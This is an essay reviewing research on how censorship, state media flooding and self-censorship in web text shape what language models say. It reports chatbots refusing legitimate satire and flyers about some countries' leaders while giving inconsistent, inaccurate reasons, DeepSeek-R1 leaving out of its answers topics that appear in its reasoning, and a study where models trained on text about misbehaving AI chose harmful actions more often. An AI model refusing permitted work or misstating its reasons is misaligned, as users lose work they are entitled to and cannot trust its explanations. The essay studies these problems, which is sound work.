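Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, describe a harm that did not show up at first in a general test score. They repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies that it had completed from human-written openings. After one round, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had barely changed (from 42.1 to 42.0), but a measure of how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations had risen from 13.2 to 15.8. By the fifth round, that measure had reached 19.4 and the MMLU score had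 fallen to 32.1. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the inequality rose and then fell almost back to its starting level. The study is therefore clearer evidence of an early rise in inequality than of a lasting one, and it measured stereotypes rather than opinions.

Among released models, newer ones generally make a wider range of claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by asking 27 models about 155 topics and sorting 70 million claims from the answers by meaning. GPT-5 was the most diverse model, but the top 40 Google results for each topic were at least 18.7% more diverse. Larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones.

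A model can become more varied while losing a rare view. Wright and colleagues used a diversity score that equals the number of different claims when all are equally common, and gives little weight to very rare ones. If a model makes ten common claims equally often and an eleventh once in 1,000 times, its score is about 10.06. If a new claim as common as the other ten replaces the rare one, the score rises to 11. The team also left out niche topics, where a few writers may supply most of the human text.

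Even counting how often a view appears can miss part of the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models on pictures of clothing and accessories, altering some of the generated pictures before each new round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Complaints about a hospital could change in the same way. A model might still write that staffing "could be better" as often as before, but claim much less often that patients are in danger.

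## How censored and state-shaped text changes what models say

Some governments have already skewed the public record on a larger scale than any experiment could. They delete criticism, frighten people out of writing it and publish large amounts of their own text. Developers then train models on the resulting text. If this changes what models say, the effect should be easiest to find in the languages of these countries. Most of the evidence comes from China, where media controls are strong and well documented.

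### Two Chinese encyclopedias

The Chinese government has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Most people in mainland China instead use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia owned by the technology company Baidu. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before it appears and requires editors to register under their real names. Pages on sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, may cite only government media. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) report that they received an error message when they tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square.

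They then compared what software learns from the two encyclopedias. They used word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words that often appear together have similar lists. To measure how favourably an encyclopedia treats a word such as "democracy", they calculated

favourability = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

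If "democracy" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words such as "stability" and 0.20 to words such as "chaos", its favourability is 0.10. Yang and Roberts calculated this score for groups of related words, then divided the difference in favourability between the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a negative number means that the subject has a lower favourability in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

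| Subject | Compared with propaganda themes (stability, chaos) | Compared with general praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of these results match what the Chinese government promotes, although the general word list shows no clear difference for freedom or collective action. Oddly, Baidu Baike links dissidents more closely to chaos but not to general criticism. Yang and Roberts think this is because censors allow so little text about dissidents that the software learns no strong association. Of 18 dissidents they checked, two-thirds had more links from pages on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Censorship may therefore leave a model with little to say about a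 subject, whereas propaganda can make the subject look good or bad.

The differences also affected a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same examples but embeddings from different encyclopedias. Overall accuracy was similar (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed that programs with Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a program with Wikipedia's embeddings labelled it positive, while the same program with Baidu Baike's labelled it negative.

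The study can't isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge. The block keeps most mainland residents off Wikipedia, so the two encyclopedias have different editors, who may hold different opinions regardless of censorship. Censorship has also affected Wikipedia itself. Yang and Roberts cite Zhang and Zhu's study of an earlier block, in 2005, which found that people outside the block also contributed less once they had lost much of their audience. Censorship can therefore reduce writing by people the censors can't punish.

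### State text in training data

Modern language models learn from many sources besides encyclopedias. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to trace Chinese state text from the web to the answers of commercial chatbots.

In their first study, the team searched for state-coordinated text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made mostly from Common Crawl. They compared its pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts, and with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They found 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the total, that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among pages that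 mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Among pages about football or the weather, it was close to the overall average.

When the team counted copies of both, state text was about 12 times as common as text from Chinese Wikipedia. The 3.1 million pages are about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. Most of the pages with state text copied only part of an article, and only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

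Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised state text. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state text, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so they had probably seen the state text in training. The test can't show how much of it they had seen, because models memorise only a small part of their data, mostly text that appears often.

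### What happens when a model reads more of it

The third study tested cause and effect. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news articles, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated text removed. The team then gave these versions and the original model the same short training in following English instructions. Finally, they used GPT-4o to judge, for each of 144 questions about China, whether each version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

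An unchanged version would win about half of these comparisons. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version won almost 80% of them when the questions were in Chinese. The other two also became more favourable, but less so. The 80% doesn't measure how large the differences were, but some were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

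The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that a few thousand articles may have been a large part of its Chinese-language material on Chinese politics. The articles also came last in its training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this order probably matters, and describe the result as a plausible mechanism. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model.

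Extra training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in English. This difference let the team look for state influence in commercial models, whose training it couldn't control. If Chinese state text shapes a model, its answers to the same question should favour the state more in Chinese than in English.

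### The same question in two languages

The fourth study asked commercial models political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which the team had translated into a single language to hide which one was originally in Chinese. They judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions that weren't about China. When a language model was the judge, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the bias doesn't shrink in larger models.

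The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests made to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. If users publish these pieces, favourable text can return to the web under ordinary people's names.

These comparisons don't prove that state media caused the difference. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for other reasons, and developers may have trained their models more carefully in English. The sixth study therefore looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The team asked models about each country's government in English and in the national language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which ranks countries by media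 freedom. In countries with less media freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In countries with the most media freedom, they were similar or slightly less favourable.

The pattern also held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English. But countries without a free press differ from those with one in many ways, including how much people publish online, and 37 countries are too few to separate all these influences. Waight and colleagues don't treat any one study as decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any rival explanation.

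Most of the models in the article are now old, so Waight and colleagues published a companion website that replicates the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the analysis of 37 countries on the newest models available at the time. The evidence of influence therefore no longer depends on models such as GPT-3.5. The replication doesn't include the pretraining experiment, which needs access to a model's weights.

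Governments may have produced these effects without trying. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots. China's propaganda is meant for human readers, but models learn it easily because it is free, plentiful and repetitive.

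### Flooding is not the same as silence

The pretraining experiment added propaganda to a model's training data but didn't remove any dissent. It is therefore much better evidence about flooding, where a government adds text, than about chilling effects, where critics write less.

| Invented case | Critical documents | Favourable documents | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes freely | 40 | 60 | 40% |
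| The government adds 100 favourable documents | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Fear removes 25 critical documents | 15 | 60 | 20% |

Flooding and silence both cut the critical share to 20%. But after flooding, a model can still learn from all 40 critical documents, including any facts and arguments that appear in only one of them, whereas silence removes 25 of the 40. A developer who can recognise propaganda can also undo flooding by filtering the propaganda out, but filtering can't restore the documents that people never wrote.

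The third version of Llama was a little closer to a test of how silence affects a model. It was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated text filtered out, and its answers still became more favourable to the government. Censors delete criticism from the Chinese web and many people avoid writing it, so missing dissent could explain the change. Other explanations are just as plausible. The filter may have missed some propaganda, or the people who wrote the pages may have liked their government.

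A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one on a corpus and the other on the same corpus with most of the criticism of one government replaced by neutral text of the same length. If the second model criticised that government less, or less specifically, the missing criticism alone would be the cause. None of the six studies did this, and training large models from scratch is expensive. For now, the effect of self-censorship in open societies on models is inferred from the evidence on flooding and from how models learn.

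### When other publishers leave

State media can also gain influence because other publishers withdraw. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for the websites of state-owned or state-funded media. They collected 118 million articles in 114 languages and used an existing database to separate government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

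Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. It jumped again from late 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell sharply and the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers that refused web crawlers.

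Most of the rise to 93% came from the loss of independent public broadcasters. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages between 2013 and 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled and independent shares shows that controlled outlets rose slightly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. These figures apply the database's 2025 labels to every year, although some outlets have changed category. With its 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

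Such a loss matters more in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. State media pages aren't always propaganda, since those in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori all come from independent public broadcasters. In Chinese, state outlets' own sites account for only 0.2% of pages, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by searching for copied text. Counting pages by website therefore probably underestimates how much state text a model is trained on, at least where other sites copy it.

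State media can influence a model's answers without being used to train the model. Many chatbots search for documents before they answer. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about territorial disputes and found that when a model retrieved one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments publish for foreign readers.

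### Which leaders chatbots will criticise

A model may also refuse to write criticism that it could easily produce. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), its researchers asked the models, in English and from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

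On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% of requests about the permissive one, but they varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and none. GPT-5.2 refused requests about the two groups at almost the same rate (24% and 23%), and Grok 4 Fast refused none about either. So a skewed web doesn't force a model to refuse more requests about the restrictive group.

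The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about the Saudi crown prince on the grounds that it couldn't criticise any specific political leader, but it made all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Taiwan doesn't fit the idea that models simply copy local speech laws. Criticism of the government is legal there, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. The model may have learned to avoid subjects that cause international disputes.

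When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones, often citing human rights. But they were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. Of the 232 answers about restrictive countries that advised against protest, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive countries. A warning about danger to protesters makes sense for someone in Bangkok, but it is mostly irrelevant to someone in Brisbane, and giving it there extends the effect of a restrictive law to a country where the protest is legal.

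The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. It suggests that weak associations from training data might explain some of the differences, and that the more consistent behaviour probably comes from later training. Companies may also have legal or commercial reasons to avoid offending some governments. The test covered only ten places and a few prompts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

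### Separating the corpus from company policy

A company's rules can suppress information that a model has learned. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) looks for this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that, unusually, shows the reasoning it writes before each answer. The researchers asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. It gave no answer on 12 of them, or 1.9%. On another 72, about 11%, the topic's key words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Neither happened with 20 less sensitive topics.

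In those 72 cases the model's training data evidently included something about the subject, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. The method is crude, since an answer could discuss a topic in different words. It also can't be used to determine whether the company trained the model to avoid the subject or filtered the answer afterwards. Answers about Chinese history may reflect a different problem. About a quarter of those prompts triggered suppression, yet the answers generally stayed close to the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that both the reasoning and the answers may have drifted from the question, because of a filter in the underlying model or a bias in its training data.

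Comparing responses to similar requests can reveal what triggers a model's refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers refused much more often when the setting was China. They also reacted more strongly to requests that could help people organise than to criticism, and even refused to help with peaceful rallies in support of the government.

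Propaganda alone can't easily explain that last result. A model trained on praise for the government should agree to promote a rally supporting it. Earlier research on Chinese censorship found that officials tolerate a lot of criticism but suppress posts that might lead people to act together, whatever their politics. Chinese rules also require AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. The refusals therefore look more like deliberate policy than a side effect of the training data. Still, Liu and colleagues caution that comparing models by country of origin mixes the effects of training data, regulation and developers' choices. They also found the gap in open-weight models, so filters on the companies' servers can't fully explain it.

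In the *Nature* article, GPT-4o's answers were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, which is what a skewed Chinese corpus would produce. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. A bias that strong in both languages probably results largely from DeepSeek's own choices, which could include its choice of training text.

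### How much post-training undoes

Developers might be able to correct the effects of a skewed corpus later by training the model on better answers. The Llama experiment gives only weak evidence on this, because the model kept its new views after a short course of training on English instructions, and commercial post-training is far more extensive. A better test is to vary one kind of text during pretraining and then give every model the same post-training.

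In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining text affects model behavior, using text about AI rather than politics. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of writing about AI systems that behave badly or well. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training narrowed these differences but did not remove them.

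The result shows that the balance of discussion in a corpus can affect a model's behaviour even after post-training. It doesn't measure the effect on political opinion, where developers may put more or less effort into correcting the model. The models were also small by current standards. The drop to 9% came from adding documents, so it is again closer to flooding than to silence.

The differences between companies in the Oversight Board's test suggest that post-training can greatly change how willing a model is to speak, but it is less likely to supply missing knowledge. A developer could train a model to criticise any government on request, but if nobody has dared to publish what happened in a particular prison, the model can offer only general criticism. Waight and colleagues note that a company could also translate every question into English behind the scenes, which would remove the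 gap between languages but not the state's influence on the training data.

### Filtering a censored language

The developers of TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, tried to correct the corpus before training (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, *TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). They first removed websites on lists of known propaganda sources, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. Some of the remaining Russian text was strongly hostile to Ukraine and the West, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose key words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

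Bergmanis and colleagues had two reasons for filtering their training corpus this way. The first was deliberate flooding by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. The second was that people write most Russian-language web pages under laws that suppress opposing views on the war and on LGBT people, so even sincere posts by ordinary Russians give a one-sided picture. The team knows of no earlier training corpus filtered in this way.

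The filter selects documents by topic, not by opinion, so it can't restore the balance between views in Russian. But the model is then trained on much less Russian text about the war, so more of what it learns about the war comes from Ukrainian, Polish and English text. That may well make its answers more balanced, but the team's reported benchmarks measure language skills and general knowledge, not political opinions.

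The filter probably also deleted posts by people whom Russian law was already silencing, if those posts got past the censors and into the corpus. Russians who oppose the war, or who write about being gay, use the same key words as the propagandists.

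## What future models would learn about values, dissent and candour

A model trained without Russian-language posts against the war can still learn from text in other languages that some Russians oppose it. It will probably learn less about their reasons and have little basis for judging how many do. A model can lose the knowledge that a view exists, the ability to argue it well, or a sense of how common it is without losing the other two.

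The knowledge that a view exists is the hardest for a model to lose, because it takes little text to learn. A few news reports about nurses who oppose a staffing rule may be enough, and even people who attack a view leave a record of it. To argue the view well, a model needs more text, including the reasons behind it, real cases and replies to the usual objections. If the nurses with direct experience stop writing publicly, a model can still produce a fluent paragraph about tired staff, but it can't describe what happened on a particular ward.

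A model's sense of how common a view is depends on the view's share of the training text, so it is directly distorted when people with some views stay silent more often than others. In the first section's example, fear reduced a view held by 20% of people to 11.1% of human text. A model could learn from that text that the view exists and how to defend it, but still underestimate its support by almost half.

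These and the other predictions in this section rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models lose a view that almost nobody publishes | Tested for rare words in small models, inferred for opinions |
| Models argue a view less well when its best-informed holders stop writing | Inferred |
| Models underestimate a view when its holders write less than others | Inferred, mainly from experiments that added text |
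| Models leave out minority views unless someone asks for them | Tested, but the cause may not be the corpus |
| Models learn less about stigmatised experiences when anonymous writers fall silent | Inferred |
| Models' answers change what people think and then publish | Tested in part, mostly by simulation |

### Knowing a view without voicing it

The way software turns a model's probabilities into answers can leave out a view the model has learned. Suppose someone asks whether a staffing rule is safe, and the model gives "safe" a probability of 70% and "unsafe" 30%. If the software always picks the most likely answer, "unsafe" never appears. A "temperature" setting of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so "unsafe" appears 15.5% of the time.

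Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured this gap with questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked three open models to estimate what percentage of a country's people had chosen each answer. They also had each model reply as a typical member of that country and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions. The estimates were slightly more evenly spread than real opinion, while the probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two options.

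A test on American politics had a similar result. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used 84 survey questions and 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate in 77.3% of cases when asked for a group's spread of opinion than when asked to play 20 individual members of the group. The simulated members agreed with one another much more than real people did.

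GPT-4o-mini's training data may include summaries of that survey, since the results came out seven months before the data's cutoff. Published polls could teach a model how common a view is even after the people who hold it stop posting. But nobody polls nurses about one hospital's staffing rule, so a model has little to learn from on that subject except what people write.

Models also understate the range of opinion within groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that they consistently overestimate how common a group's main opinion is, and so underrepresent or omit minority views. A model that plays a nurse may therefore give the opinion people most often attribute to nurses.

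Filling gaps in the training data would not fully fix how models represent minority opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers gave models 1,000 people's opinions on a question and asked for a summary. Every model did worse at representing the opinions of people who considered themselves a minority. The prompt included those people's own words, so missing training data can't be the main reason.

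Developers can train models to mention more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for presenting several defensible perspectives by default, and reports that it works even with relatively small models. The method is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society accepts at a given time, and a view that people are afraid to publish may well lie outside that range. Any such method also needs a list of views to cover, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible.

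### Whose opinions models reflect

Research on this question began to grow quickly in 2023, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published OpinionQA, a test built from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to each answer with how different groups had responded, and found a mismatch about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies still use the method.

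The usual score runs from 0 to 1, and for a question whose answers lie on a scale it is

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two spreads of opinion) / (number of options − 1)

The distance measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. A model can score high on this measure without knowing much about a country. Mongolia was the second-best match of the 66 countries and regions for the written estimates of OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so an uninformed guess that divides people evenly comes close to the truth.

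Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, found that DeepSeek-V3 failed to capture what Chinese people with low incomes or no college education think about capitalism. These people may publish less than others, which might explain the failure, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of corpora with models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They used language models to classify samples from six datasets used to train three families of open models. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents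 in tests.

The team then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions correlated strongly (0.88) with those in their training data. Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training, which suggests that the companies' later choices didn't create it.

A correlation can't prove that the documents caused the models' positions. The positions in the pretraining datasets were very similar on all eight issues, so the study couldn't show what a model would learn from a corpus with a different balance of views. The lean to the left also isn't evidence that fear keeps conservatives from writing, because it could come from any of the four factors in the first section's formula, not only from how much people write.

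### What dissent leaves behind

Theories of public opinion make more specific predictions about the text that remains when people hide what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modelled a person who chooses which political position to take in public. The person's total benefit is

benefit = reputation from the public position + integrity from staying close to the private one

Suppose a nurse gets 5 units of reputation and 1 of integrity from supporting the staffing rule, and 2 of reputation and 3 of integrity from opposing it. Supporting the rule gives her 6 units in total and opposing it gives her 5, so she falsifies her preference. If more colleagues speak out and the reputation from opposing it rises to 4, opposing it gives her 7 units and she changes sides. Her switch makes opposition a little safer for the next nurse, so a small event can set off a sudden reversal.

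Kuran argues that revolutions surprise almost everyone because people hide their real views in public. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he fled. A model trained on Iranians' public statements from that September would probably have overestimated his support too. More text of the same kind would not have helped, because people were misrepresenting their views there as well.

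Over a longer period the views themselves can disappear. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argues that people who never hear an idea in public eventually stop thinking of it, and that later generations treat the matter as settled. Beliefs that rest only on what others seem to think are more likely to disappear this way than beliefs based on direct observation. Members of the public need someone to tell them that a rule is dangerous, but a nurse can see patients come to harm.

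People may also change their private views to match what they say. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) describes this as one reason some norms survive without people having to keep pretending to support them. A corpus would then reflect current opinion accurately but contain few of the arguments that might have led people to a different view.

The spiral of silence theory, which Stoycheff's surveillance experiment tested, also implies that people are more likely to keep writing if they think their view is gaining ground. For *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans whether they would discuss a controversial subject with strangers on a long train journey. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 229 welcomed the prospect and 388 saw it as a danger. Of the supporters, 53% were willing to talk about it,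 compared with 28% of the opponents. The opponents therefore made up 63% of these people but only about 47% of those willing to speak.

On two other subjects the smaller side spoke up at least as readily as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggests that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" who no longer mind isolation. If such people write most of the remaining public text in support of a view, a model would learn that view from its most committed holders. It might then present opposition to the staffing rule as more extreme than it is, because the nurses with moderate objections have stopped posting. This prediction is untested, and the original survey measured what people said they would do in conversation.

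Censors leave a different pattern. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tracked which posts disappeared from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Censors removed about 80% of posts on events that could bring people together, such as protests, and about 10% of posts on policies and other news. In both groups, posts that supported the government were as likely to disappear as posts that criticised it. Censors even deleted posts about a false rumour that salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops.

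Suppose people write 100 critical posts about a protest and 100 about food prices, and censors leave 20 about the protest and 90 about prices. A model trained on the remaining posts would see many complaints about prices but learn little about the protest, even though the balance between praise and criticism of the protest might be accurate. It could represent discontent as something people feel individually and never act on together. Later crawls would not recover much, because censors removed most of these posts within a day. They also consistently deleted criticism of censorship, so the surviving text would contain few clues about what was missing.

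The study is a limited guide to current training data because it is 15 years old and missed posts that people never wrote or that sites blocked before publication. King and colleagues expect the unobserved discussions to include those that most concern the government. *Dilemma of Criticism* also discusses a rival account, in which Chinese censors tend to ban news that directly threatens the regime's legitimacy. If that account is right, more of the missing text would be criticism.

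### New controversies are the most exposed

Old text protects a model from some of these losses. Suppose a corpus contains ten units of text about a long-standing question, written before a chill began, and 20% of it is dissent. People then write five more units, of which fear has reduced the dissenting share to 11.1%. Dissent makes up

(10 × 20% + 5 × 11.1%) / 15 = 17.0%

of the total. On a question that arose after the chill there is no old text, so the share is 11.1%.

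The damage also lasts longer on a new question. If the fear ends and people write five more units of text with dissent back at the original 20%, the overall share of dissent recovers to 17.8% on the old question but only 15.6% on the new one. These figures are invented and assume that a developer gives old and new text equal weight. Old text would offer less protection if the developer favoured recent pages or if frightened authors deleted their old posts.

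A model could therefore seem unaffected in tests on abortion or the death penalty, which people have argued about for decades, and still give a distorted picture of opinion on a new surveillance law. Old text can also mislead if opinion has really changed since it was written. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses successive rounds of the World Values Survey to examine which historical period's opinions models reflect. A model that matched an earlier period on old questions would fit the prediction, but the match would not show that fear was the reason.

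### Admitting mistakes, illness and doubt

People can be less candid in public writing for reasons unrelated to politics. They hide addiction, mental illness or mistakes at work because they fear shame or losing their jobs. The writing that remains gives a more flattering account of ordinary life.

Psychologists have studied a related problem called pluralistic ignorance, in which people are wrong about what others do or think. Ross and Wang give the example of American students who drink heavily partly because they believe it is normal. Rates of binge drinking have slowly fallen as students' beliefs about it changed, but a 2018 study found that those beliefs were still inaccurate. If students post about parties but seldom about evenings at home, a model trained on their posts would probably make the same mistake.

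Anonymity should make candour easier. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and Ross and Wang argue that people must trust the ballot's secrecy before they reveal views they normally hide. Pseudonymous forums offer less protection than a secret ballot, and that protection weakens as language models get better at identifying authors.

Suppose the nurse who gave a patient the wrong medicine asks a future model what to do. The model would still have learned from hospital policies that she should report the error. But if nurses had stopped writing anonymously about their mistakes, its training data would contain little about how managers reacted, what the nurses regretted, or how they went back to work. The model's answer might be correct and still leave her thinking that hardly anyone else had been in her position.

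Researchers could test this prediction with the same paired design as for missing political criticism. They could pretrain two small models, one with anonymous first-person accounts of illness and error and one without. Nurses and patients could then judge the models' answers without knowing which model produced them.

### Why the damage may be limited

The public web was never a fair sample of opinion, so a chill affects a corpus that is already unbalanced. Even in conversation, some people speak up much more than others. In Noelle-Neumann's surveys, 45% of men and 29% of women were willing to discuss a controversial subject. The figure was 47% for executives and senior civil servants but 19% for farmers. A small share of users also writes most social media content.

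A chilling effect could make a corpus more representative. Suppose 20% of people hold a view and write twice as much as everyone else, so they produce a third of the text. If fear halves their writing, their share falls to 20%. A model trained on the corpus would then estimate more accurately how common the view is. But the corpus would lose some of their arguments and evidence, so the model might become worse at explaining the view.

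The baseline objection is therefore strong against treating the earlier web as a measure of public opinion, but much weaker against the claim that silence removes knowledge. It also gives no reason to expect fear to usually correct an imbalance, since people who were already quiet, such as those in insecure jobs, may also have the most to lose.

Books, court records, transcripts of public inquiries and licensed newspaper archives can fill some gaps, because they preserve dissent that never appeared on a forum. A nurse who won't post online may testify if called to an inquiry, or a journalist may quote her anonymously. These sources cover major disputes better than small ones, because most hospitals never have an inquiry. They also take time to appear, so they help least with new controversies. People who write to influence models may fill other gaps, but mostly on subjects they already care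 about.

Fear of consequences also stops some people from posting threats or racist insults, and a corpus may be better without that text. The size of this benefit is unclear because developers already filter out a lot of abusive text. Fear may not deter the worst offenders, and abuse itself silences its targets, as it did the novelist Stephanie Feldman. The benefit depends on whether a particular chilling effect mainly silences abusers or their victims.

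Finally, developers choose many of a model's values during post-training. A company that wants its model to be honest or to respect dissent can train it to do so rather than rely on web text, although post-training does less to supply missing facts. A model's values are also easier to correct than a mistaken belief about how many people share them, because a company can state the values it wants but may have no independent measure of public opinion. Chilling effects therefore probably threaten a model's knowledge of what people think more than its own stated values.

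### If people learn public opinion from models

People judge which opinions are safe partly from what others say. Noelle-Neumann thought they relied almost entirely on the mass media for anything beyond their own circle. Chatbots could take over part of that role. If a model's answers understate support for a view, people who hold it may feel more isolated and write less, and the next model's training data would then contain even less of their text.

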